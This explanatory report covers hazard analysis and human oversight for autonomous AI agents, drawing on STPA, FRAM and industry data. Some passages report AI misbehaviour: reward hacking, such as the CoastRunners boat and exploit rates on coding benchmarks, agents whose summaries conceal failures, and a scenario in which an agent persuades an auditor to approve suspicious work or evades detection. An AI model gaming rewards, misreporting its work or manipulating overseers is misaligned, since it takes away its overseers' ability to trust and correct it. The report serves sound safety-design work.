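# Designing AI systems and human oversight to handle emergent behaviour as autonomy grows

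## What emergent behaviour is and why autonomy makes it harder to manage

Emergent behaviour in an AI system is behaviour that its designers did not specify or foresee. It can be welcome, such as a skill nobody planned for, or it can do damage. The risk of damage is greater with an agent, an AI system with tools that let it act over many steps, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. A person can ignore a strange answer from a chatbot, but when an agent takes a strange step, it has already changed something in the world. Autonomy is the degree to which a system decides and acts without human direction. As autonomy grows, the system takes more steps before anyone checks them.

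### Where unforeseen behaviour comes from

Unforeseen behaviour can come from a model's training, from interaction between parts or agents, and from the way people and organisations use a system.

In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust a model so that it earns a higher numerical score, called the reward. The reward stands in for what the developers want, but a model can also earn a high reward in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a classic case, in which the company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward finishing it. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well, but this one found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in circles and knocked over the same three targets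 each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way on the track.

Language models show the same pattern in office and programming work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on tasks with tools, found exploit rates from 0 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The zero rates apply only to the exploits available in this benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, compares R1-Zero's rate with 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero. The difference suggests that this training raised the exploit rate, though the comparison covers only one pair of models from one family.

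AI agents can cause problems when they interact, even if each one works as intended. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market full of AI traders. Each trades competently, but together they herd towards early signals and drown out minority views, so the market price carries less information than the market's owner intended. In a small experiment reported in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Johnson (2026) isolated the effect of interaction by connecting two identical copies of GPT-2, an early and very small language model. One copy sent messages to the other and received no replies. The receiving copy then behaved in ways that it did not when alone, and when Johnson reversed the direction of the messages, the other copy changed instead. A tester who examined each copy separately would have missed this effect, though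 its size may not carry over to the models that companies now deploy, which are very different from GPT-2.

Engineers most easily overlook emergent behaviour that comes from how people use a system, because it can appear without any change to the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a police example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool, and observers worried that it was in effect making the decisions. People also change their behaviour once they know a system is in use. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) draws from this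 the strong conclusion that nobody can observe in advance how a system will perform at scale among people and agents who adapt to it, because that situation has never existed.

### Why a list of forbidden acts falls short

One way to manage emergent behaviour is to write down what the system must not do and enforce it. This works very well for some machines, but it depends on knowing both the system and its setting. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of automated fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for any person to supervise. Engineers can describe the pump and every relevant situation mathematically, set limits, and use software to keep the pump within them.

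People want AI agents because nobody has to spell out the steps for them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this flexibility makes it impossible to list all the action sequences and failures beforehand. For example, an agent that picks one of ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible paths, and real agents have more options and longer tasks.

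Rules about types of action are easier to manage than rules about sequences, but they also have gaps. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from an international meeting of AI scientists, notes that people can split some harmful tasks into subtasks that are each harmless. A filter that inspects one action at a time would pass every subtask. Whether an action is harmful also depends on context, since the same laboratory protocol can be used in a vaccine programme or to make a weapon.

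Telling a model what not to do is worthwhile but only partly effective. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four open models on coding tasks under instructions that ranged from requesting reward hacking to forbidding it. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the behaviour but did not prevent it. A limit outside the model is stronger because it does not rely on the model's compliance. For example, an agent without the password to a payment system cannot use that password to pay anyone. However, someone has to think of the limit first, which is difficult because emergent behaviour is by definition unanticipated.

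So prevention misses some emergent behaviour, which the design has to handle through detection, intervention and learning. Detection finds behaviour that nobody listed in advance, and intervention limits the harm it does. Learning turns each discovery into a new limit or test, and it has to continue for as long as the system runs because the conditions of use change. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on someone in the car being able to take the wheel. If the operator starts carrying children alone, the plan fails even though the car and its code are the same.

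### Oversight, control and the loop

Human oversight is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. This follows the working definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which counts oversight as successful when it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because the monitoring is deliberate, an organisation has to give somebody the job, the training and the time. A customer who happens to notice an error is not an overseer. Interventions range from correcting one output or halting a process to retraining the model.

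Two common forms of human oversight differ in what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. For example, an agent might draft refunds and hold them until a clerk approves them. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In this case, the agent would pay the refunds while the clerk followed them on a screen with a stop button, and payments would continue even if the clerk were away.

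The phrase "human in the loop" has several meanings in practice. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three traditions. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises grave actions; and in machine learning, the person gives feedback for training. The user of an agent may now do all three at once, usually while trying to get other work done. Manheim and Homewood argue that saying a human is in the loop does not show whether anyone meaningfully supervises the system.

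"Control" causes more confusion, because authors use it in incompatible ways. Manheim and Homewood reserve it for operational measures that prevent failures, applied before or while a system runs. For them, oversight happens either after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair and incentives. By their definitions, confining an agent to a closed computing environment (a sandbox) is control, while auditing last month's logs is oversight. Singapore AISI defines control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, which is close to what Gaube and colleagues call oversight. The boundary between control and oversight also depends on what one counts as part of the system. An inspector at the end of a production line can be treated as an outside overseer or as a component of the line.

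Despite these differences, oversight can prevent a failure only if it is backed by some form of control, as Manheim and Homewood point out. For example, experts who attack a system before release to find its faults don't prevent any failures until someone fixes those faults.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to be an effective overseer, all of them necessary. The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to change the system or its effects, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it. They also need self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

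Oversight without the power to intervene is the easier failure to recognise. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An overseer with a broken stop button is equally powerless, and there is the added harm that everyone believes the button works.

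Giving people the power to override a system they do not understand can be worse, because the safeguard looks complete on paper. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software could push the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Boeing relied on pilots to handle unusual cases, but they knew too little about the software and had too little training on it. In emergencies, they hesitated or struggled to override it. Two fatal crashes followed in 2018 and 2019. Software review has a similar problem. A programmer can reject any change that a language model proposes to a large codebase, but Manheim and Homewood observe that even active developers often do not understand what a change will do. The power to reject changes offers little protection when programmers cannot tell which ones to reject.

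### Autonomy belongs to the deployment

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a choice its developers make rather than an automatic result of using a capable model. They separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which an agent's tools can increase or limit. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody checking. Giving it a browser, a code editor and a file system would greatly increase its agency, but its autonomy would be low if it had to consult its user before each action.

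Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) complicates the idea that the developer's choice settles the matter. The company studied how customers used Claude Code, its programming agent, and concluded that the model, the user and the product together determine autonomy. Its data show each of them at work:

- The product asks by default for manual approval of each action.
- Users drift away from that default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time; by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40 per cent.
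- The model stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Over roughly three months to January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted run length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, but it should have come in jumps if more capable models were the only cause. These figures come from one company's product, and mostly from software engineering, where results are unusually easy to check.

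The two accounts are compatible if design sets the range of autonomy available to a system and use determines where in that range it operates. A developer can release an agent that asks about everything and find months later that many customers have turned the questions off. Anyone who needs a limit to hold must therefore build it so that users cannot remove it as they grow more confident, and must measure autonomy after release as well as set it beforehand.

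### How the overseer's job changes

According to Mitchell and colleagues, oversight became harder in stages as systems moved from making single predictions to writing open-ended text and then to taking actions. The comparison below applies their account to three ordinary jobs.

| | One prediction | One long answer | A thousand-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A risk score for a loan applicant | A ten-page market report | Rebuilding a firm's billing software |
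| What the overseer judges | Whether the score is right | Whether a text with no single correct version is accurate and fit for use | Whether each action is acceptable, and where the whole sequence is heading |
| When the overseer can act | Before anyone uses the score | Before anyone uses the report | During the work, after earlier steps have taken effect |
| What slips through | A plausible wrong score | Invented facts in fluent prose | One harmful action among hundreds of routine ones |

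A task's length alone can make it hard to oversee. At twenty seconds a step, a person needs more than five and a half hours to check every step of a thousand-step task, which may well be longer than the agent takes to do it. If each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error, a rate that would be excellent for a single prediction, the chance of at least one such error in the whole task is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Reading only the agent's closing summary does not solve this, because agents sometimes produce summaries that conceal failures, as Mitchell and colleagues report.

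People already supervise AI agents less on complex tasks, where unforeseen actions have the most room to occur. On Anthropic's public programming interface, 87 per cent of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper bounds. One reason Anthropic gives for the difference is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

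Manheim and Homewood want developers to include supervision in a system's requirements from the planning stage, and note that developers often add risk analysis later. The natural order is to analyse hazards before building, then set limits on autonomy and assign overseers, often in several layers. Designers then test for unspecified behaviour, decide which actions need human approval, and build ways to pause the system, undo its actions and shut it down. They also design the system to accept interruption. After release, they monitor the system and act on what they find, keep the overseers attentive and competent, and check that the oversight works. They may have to return to the hazard analysis if something unexpected happens at any stage.

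## Analysing hazards before the system is built

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm, ideally while there is still time to change the design. Nobody can list in advance everything an AI agent might do, but a design team can list the outcomes it refuses to accept and the commands that should prevent them, and then work out how each command could go wrong. For example, a stop command fails if it arrives after the damage is done, whatever the agent was doing.

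### Accidents in which no part fails

In older safety engineering methods, analysts look for parts that fail. To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from an accident and works down to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and follows the effects upwards. Both methods suit a cooling system with pumps and valves, where engineers know the parts and how they break.

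They are weaker where harm comes from the way working parts fit together. Google's reliability engineers describe such a case in an article for USENIX, a computing association. Google uses a program that automatically reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than that. In 2021 the program received usage figures that were far too low for a critical service, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks before such a cut took effect, so that somebody could step in, but nobody was told about the pending cut. It went ahead and caused a significant outage.

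The wrong figure was a fault, so a fault tree could have included it. But the program that made the cut worked as designed, and so did the delay. No warning was sent because nobody had designed a component to send one, so an analyst who lists the parts and their failures has nowhere to record the missing warning.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that every AI in a system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looks for such hazards at a generic leading AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that internally uses a coding agent able to change the company's own software. The paper focuses on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer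 reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

Fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) were considered and set aside. A fault tree needs an identifiable triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may not have one. Numerical risk models, which combine the probabilities of the steps that lead to an accident, were also rejected. There is no agreed list of steps for loss of control, and there has been no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate.

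### Losses, hazards and constraints

One method of hazard analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of an accident model by Nancy Leveson of MIT. In this model, safety depends on a person or machine keeping the system within safe bounds, and accidents result from inadequate control. Engineers have used STPA widely in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry.

An STPA team first draws a boundary around the system and lists the losses its stakeholders will not accept. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary at the edge of the company and listed six losses to the developer, including the loss of proprietary information, reputation, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They deliberately left out losses to society to keep the analysis from becoming too diffuse, so harm to outsiders counts only when it also harms the company. A regulator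 repeating the exercise would need to add losses to society to the list.

The team then identifies hazards, which STPA defines as states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One of the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues found is a mismatch between the safeguards and the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. For example, a company might replace its coding agent with a more capable one but keep the monitoring it had set up for the old one. This mismatch may cause no harm for months, just as Google's quota system was in a hazardous state for weeks before the outage. Hazards are a more useful target than accidents because a team that notices a hazardous state can still get out of it.

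Turning a hazard around gives a constraint, a condition that the system has to meet. Carlucci and colleagues wrote three for the mismatch:

- Safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times.
- If the safeguards fall behind, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can cover.
- If harm follows, the company must halt the model, audit everything it did in the meantime and repair the damage. It must not restart the model until it has validated the safeguards against the capabilities the model has shown.

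To keep safeguards ahead of the model at all times, a company has to know what the model can do, and it may learn some of that only through use. Much therefore depends on how quickly it detects that the model's capabilities exceed what the safeguards can handle.

### Controllers, commands and feedback

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The diagram for the coding agent has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself, which counts as a controller because it writes code and runs commands. The company's codebase is at the bottom. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The safety team can also stop it, or replace its output with that of a model the team trusts.

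Every controller acts on a model of what it controls, which STPA practitioners call a process model. Many accidents happen because this model is wrong or out of date. For example, a safety team whose information about an agent is half an hour old may make a decision that would have been right then but no longer is.

Google's engineers use a checklist from the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby to find weak controllers. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of the system and a way to observe it. These largely match the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective human overseer. Only self-control has no counterpart in Ashby's list, which also covers machines that don't need it. If an overseer lacks power or information, the diagram will be missing the arrow down to the system or the arrow back up, so engineers can see either problem before anyone writes software.

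When the engineers applied STPA to the quota program, they found they had studied the command path closely but understood the feedback path much less well. They have since seen the same imbalance in other systems.

### The stop command that comes too late

The team now considers how each command could create a hazard. In STPA, this can happen in four ways: nobody gives the command, somebody gives it when it is unsafe, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or too briefly. The result is a list of unsafe control actions. The table shows part of the list by Carlucci and colleagues.

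| | The safety team stops the agent | The agent writes code |
|---|---|---|
| Command missing | The agent goes on producing dangerous output | The agent does not carry out a valid task |
| Command unsafe in itself | The team stops an agent that is working normally | The code contains security flaws or other harmful content |
| Wrong time | The stop comes after the agent has produced harmful output | The agent starts before it has the full specification, or carries on after a stop command |
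| Wrong duration | No case listed | No case listed |

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a similar internal research agent and gives an example of wrong duration. After an attempted leak of company secrets, the responsible team might keep the system shut down long after investigating and fixing the problem.

Stopping an agent that is working normally can be unsafe. A false alarm can make people less willing to give or obey the next stop command. An abrupt stop can also interrupt the agent halfway through a change and leave the software corrupted.

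The last step is to find the loss scenarios, the causes behind each unsafe control action. The team checks each part of the control loop in turn. The controller may make a wrong decision from correct information, or its information may be wrong, late or missing. The command may never reach the agent, or it may arrive but not have the expected effect, for example because the agent has already started other processes.

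Carlucci and colleagues highlight two reasons a stop command can come too late. The first is procedural delay, in which the safety team correctly sees that it must stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes so long that stopping no longer helps. The second is delayed feedback, in which a warning exists but waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team. They also list warnings that go unnoticed among routine data, and harmful output that automated systems have already picked up by the time the command arrives. All of these can happen even when every component works. In the public documents behind the example, a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends, which is slow given that an agent can take many actions in a minute.

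The causes need different remedies. Faster monitoring helps a team whose warnings sit in a queue, but a team that has to wait for three managers to agree needs permission to stop the agent on the spot. Mylius traces a delayed shutdown to causes that neither remedy would address and that an engineer looking only at the software would miss. In his scenario, the team detects an attempted leak but lets the agent continue with extra monitoring, because the company is under competitive pressure to finish its research. The security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown, and the people who decide underestimate the possible damage.

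Even for this simple system, Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios. They checked them and had a second instance of the model group them into about 30 general types. They present the result as a set of candidates and do not rank them, because they had no data on how often each one occurs. A company with its own incident records could rank them. Mylius suggests that a team short of time can work out only the unsafe control actions that lead to its worst losses. The team still needs a full diagram of the control structure.

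The scenarios then become design requirements. For the related hazard of an agent that outpaces its overseers, Carlucci and colleagues require the system to slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up. A requirement like this is much easier to meet while the system is still being designed.

### Missing owners in a published safety concept

An STPA diagram can make it look as though somebody is responsible for a command when nobody is. Analysts can check for this at the planning stage with System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). They examine a description of how an organisation intends to run a system and check whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody is responsible for each safety duty and whether the controllers coordinate. Carlucci and colleagues recommend doing STECA before STPA, but they ran their methods in parallel and have not tested that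 order.

AI companies do not publish such a description in one place, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and laws already in force. Where these sources did not assign a duty to anyone, the researchers recorded a gap instead of assuming a sensible answer. They planned a second pass to compare the requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and mark each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

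The first pass produced about 50 findings. The companies describe their enforcement in some detail, including access controls, closed computing environments, monitoring and code review. Findings about enforcement mostly concern quantities, such as whether people can review code as fast as agents change it. The companies publish much less about who is in charge. Four duties have no named holder:

- keeping the policy on the model's access to sensitive resources up to date
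- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model's use
- reporting incidents to the regulator

SB 53, a 2025 California law on advanced AI, requires risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible for them.

The documents describe the list of commands an agent may run without approval, the access rules, the automated security tests and the limits of the closed environments, but they don't say who decides what these should be. Code reviewers examine one change at a time, so many small, reasonable exceptions can add up to a very permissive system that nobody approved as a whole.

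The gaps also favour expansion. A senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete. The companies mention an ability to pause or restrict a model if confidence in it drops, but do not say who holds it. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that nobody has the authority to contract deployment to match the existing authority to expand it. This slightly overstates the contrast, since their own list of commands gives the safety officer general decisions about restricting deployment, but nobody is assigned the decision to pull back a model already in use. If an organisation has to work out during an emergency who makes that decision, the procedural delay will make a stop command late.

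These findings are about public documents. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have assigned all these duties internally without disclosing it. A team designing its own system can easily check whether it has assigned these duties by going through its plan and writing a name next to each command, including the commands that reduce what the agent may do.

### How ordinary variation adds up

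Controls that have owners and work on the first day can still weaken over time. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) addresses this decline. It starts from the observation that people and machines never do a job exactly the same way twice. For example, a reviewer may be thorough in the morning and hurried before a deadline, and both reviews may be acceptable. The analyst looks for several acceptable variations that could combine to produce an unacceptable outcome.

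Carlucci and colleagues described the work around the coding agent as six linked activities. A developer sets a task, the agent writes code, reviewers and automatic checks decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring system examines what the agent did. One group provides the computing infrastructure and another sets policies and permissions. Most of the links between these activities lead to the decision to accept or reject new code. The reviewer has the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the review rules and, in principle, a risk score from the monitoring system. But Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that happens after a session ends, so the score may arrive after the code is in use.

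They derived four patterns from these links. In one, correlated drift, a company relaxes several controls over weeks or months, each for a good reason. It grants exceptions to permissions, deletes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keeps the same review requirements while the number of changes grows. Productivity pressure, tiredness with false alarms and growing trust drive all of these adjustments, so the controls weaken together. Suppose three independent checks each miss one fault in ten. Together they will miss one in a thousand. If all three drift until each misses one in five, they will together miss eight in a thousand. If they also come to miss the same faults, the figure approaches one in five.

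When a company swaps in an upgraded model, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitoring still reflects the previous model's behaviour. The risk is greatest when staff get the new model before testing is finished or the monitors are updated. Correlated drift also leaves safeguards that no longer match the model, but it needs a different defence because it happens without an upgrade date for which the company can schedule a check.

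The third pattern, codebase saturation, is a feedback loop in which the agent reads the company's code before writing more, and its own contributions become part of what it reads next time. After some months, many of the tests and much of the documentation reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, the tests meant to catch it may miss it too.

In rationale-anchored review, the agent delivers its code with an explanation of why the code is right. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent says, and may not ask whether the code should do that. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen to careful reviewers with plenty of time. As a simple remedy, a team could test showing reviewers the code first and the explanation only after they have noted their own concerns.

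All four patterns are hypotheses. FRAM is a method for studying work as people actually do it, which requires direct observation, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which describe work as companies imagine it. In Anthropic's data on its programming agent, experienced users let the agent run with full automatic approval more often than beginners did. This fits the idea of drift, but it concerns individual users, not a company's policies. Carlucci and colleagues also discarded two patterns that did not hold up, which makes their analysis more credible. One of these, in which data leaked out as a side effect of normal work, was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed.

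FRAM's users also assume that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid detection would violate this assumption, and the four patterns do not cover it. STPA is more flexible here. Mylius treated the trustworthiness of his research agent as unknown, and in one of his scenarios the agent persuades a human auditor to approve work that the auditor would otherwise have found suspicious. FRAM also needed adjusting because its users normally treat technology as steady and people as variable, but a coding agent varies as much as a person does, and at machine speed.

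### Failures between person and machine

Information passes between a person and a machine at many points, including when the reviewer reads the agent's explanation. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a way to examine all of these points. An analyst draws the activities of the person and the machine side by side and marks each exchange between them. For each exchange, the analyst adapts a general list of possible failures to the case and traces each failure to its causes and effects.

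The list comes from two sets of questions. One set is about the person's intentions: whether they use the machine's output as the designer meant, rely on it where they should not, ignore it, or abuse it. The other set is about the machine's behaviour:

- How often is the output acceptable, and do the bad outputs have a pattern?
- Does the same input always give the same output, and does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
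- Does the machine report how confident it is?
- Does its performance decline gradually in unfamiliar conditions, or suddenly?

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented system that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which to land aircraft. A real event in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy and complex workload missed a chance to land it earlier. In the invented case, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit it in, and the AI then shows its recommendation on the controller's screen.

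That single exchange can fail in several ways. The recommendation may keep changing, the controller may be unable to make sense of it, or it may take too long to understand. Even a correct recommendation could be useless if the controller has to decide before understanding it. Over time, these failures may lead some controllers to stop looking at the recommendations and others to keep accepting them without understanding them. Tracing the failures back, the analyst finds two likely causes: the situation is at the edge of what the system can handle, or the system responds too strongly to small changes in its data.

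Technical remedies include widening the range of conditions the system can handle, or making it keep a recommendation unchanged until the situation has changed by a set amount. Designers can also add training that gives controllers a realistic idea of when to trust the system, and a check for controllers who accept or reject an unusual share of its advice. Larwood and colleagues admit that a system may have trouble detecting when it has reached the limits of the conditions it can handle. They have not tried the method on a working system, so it is best regarded as a detailed checklist for the arrows in a control structure.

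### Comparing the analyses with later events

A useful hazard analysis should find the things that later go wrong. The closest thing to a test of this comes from aviation, in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the International Civil Aviation Organization learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that other teams had already analysed with standard methods. They did not see the record of safety events and weaknesses discovered in operation until afterwards. They had found real flaws with STPA that the standard analyses had missed. Most of them also believed that it would reveal the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice.

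Keeping the events secret until the end was a good design choice because it prevented the analysts from fitting their findings to known accidents. The results are less solid. They rest on surveys of the participants, who included only about 20 FAA experts, and the exercises were much smaller than a full aircraft certification. Thomas also co-wrote the standard handbook on STPA. The opinion about the 737 MAX came after the crashes, when people already knew what to look for.

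Google's experience supports the same conclusion. Mylius reports on a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in an existing service. Doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. In later work on other complex systems, Google's engineers found hundreds of scenarios that could have caused an outage, and fixed them before any did. Each analysis took some weeks of engineering time. Nobody can tell how many of those scenarios would have occurred, and the engineers do not report how many incidents the analyses missed.

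Controlled comparisons show more modest results. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) tested STPA and two related methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. The study measured reliability by whether the same analyst reached the same results again, so the inconsistency is not only between different analysts. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared four methods, including STPA and FRAM, against a benchmark analysis. STPA did best overall and found the largest share of the benchmark's risks. However, a different analyst applied each method, so the result may reflect differences in the analysts' skill.

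Using several analysts is a partial solution. Dallat and Salmon studied one of the related methods in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individual participants did poorly, but their combined results were much more valid. Experts who reviewed the supposed false alarms judged that some might be credible risks. This is a problem for all such studies, because a benchmark made by experts can count a real hazard as a false alarm if the experts missed it.

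None of this evidence comes from AI agents. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to check their findings against, and Mylius analysed a hypothetical deployment. The methods may still suit agents because engineers developed them for systems with the same features, namely software that works as designed, people who rely on it, and feedback that arrives late. A document from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, supports this reasoning in its own field, noting that STPA can be more effective than fault trees or FMEA for hazards with systemic causes. The older methods are still worth using where parts do break. Clark (2019) reports that research for the US electricity industry found no single method adequate for the hazards of digital control systems.

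### What an analysis can leave out

The quality of an analysis depends heavily on who does it. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They see this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to record each judgement so that others can challenge it. Mylius thinks that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough STPA for a pilot within a few weeks. Thomas and Van Houdt want a facilitator on the team, a role that usually takes years of experience on large projects. An AI company could train its own staff and hire a facilitator, but two newly trained employees working alone would probably miss a lot.

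Language models can do some of this work, and Mylius argues that STPA suits them because it divides the analysis into small, traceable tasks. But using them also introduces hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use language models for hazard analysis and identifies hazards such as model calls that leave no record, results attributed to different model versions without notice, and reports sent out with unresolved errors. A model that helps to analyse an agent may also share the agent's blind spots.

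STPA can deal with behaviour that nobody predicted, as long as the behaviour has to pass through a command or feedback path on the diagram. Its deepest limit, which more time and better analysts would not remove, is that it does not help with paths missing from the diagram. If two agents can leave messages for each other in a shared folder and the diagram shows no connection between them, the team will never consider how that connection might become unsafe. Barrett and colleagues restricted their work to a simple control system and left several harder cases for later, including systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training and systems without any single controller. They regard it as an open question whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than today's.

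The diagram can still be useful after an accident that the analysts did not anticipate. Leveson's companion method for investigations, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), uses the same kind of control structure. Investigators can compare what happened with the existing diagram and look for the missing command, feedback or connection. Because an STPA records which scenario led to which requirement, they can also see which other safeguards relied on the same mistaken assumption.

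## Setting limits on autonomy and assigning overseers

A hazard analysis identifies the commands that could cause harm. The design team then has to decide which of them the agent may give on its own, which need a person's approval, and who that person will be. An agent that asks about everything saves little work, so most organisations will want it to do much of its work alone.

### Four criteria for acting alone

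The decision depends mainly on four properties of the action. Severity is the worst harm that could plausibly follow if the action is wrong. Reversibility is how fully and easily someone could undo it. Speed is how soon the harm would arrive, especially whether a person could respond first. Ease of checking is whether a person can tell in the time available that the action is right.

The table applies these criteria to six actions an agent might take in an ordinary office. A bank or a hospital would set some of the limits differently.

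| Action | Worst plausible harm | Can somebody undo it? | How soon harm arrives | Ease of checking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise files the user can already open | The user relies on a wrong summary | Yes, by correcting it | Hours or days | Easy if the summary links to the files | The agent |
| Move an internal meeting | Several people lose an hour | Yes | Hours | Easy | The agent, which tells everyone invited |
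| Lock an account after a suspicious sign-in | An employee cannot work for a while | Yes, in minutes | Within minutes if nobody acts | Hard at first, easier later | The agent, with a person reviewing straight afterwards |
| Email a price quote to a customer | The firm has to honour a wrong price | No, the firm can only send a correction | Minutes | Easy, against the price list | A person |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | The money goes to a fraudster | Sometimes, with the bank's help | The same day | Fairly easy if there is a matching order | The agent for known suppliers up to a small daily total, otherwise a person |
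| Delete old records from the shared archive | The firm loses records it must keep by law | Only from a backup | Perhaps months later | Hard, with thousands of files | A person, after a waiting period |

The need to act quickly can be a reason to give an agent more autonomy. If the agent has to wait for approval to lock a compromised account at three in the morning, the intruder keeps access until somebody wakes up. Locking the account wrongly does little harm because a colleague can unlock it. Deleting the account would also keep the intruder out, but it is unsuitable for autonomous action because it isn't reversible.

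Human approval would do little to protect the archive, since nobody can read thousands of files before agreeing to delete them. It is better to restrict the agent to moving files into a holding folder, where they stay for some months, so that people have time to notice that something is missing and restore it.

The limit on payments applies to the daily total because a limit on single payments is easy to get around, even by accident. An agent that may pay up to £500 at a time can settle a £5,000 bill in ten instalments.

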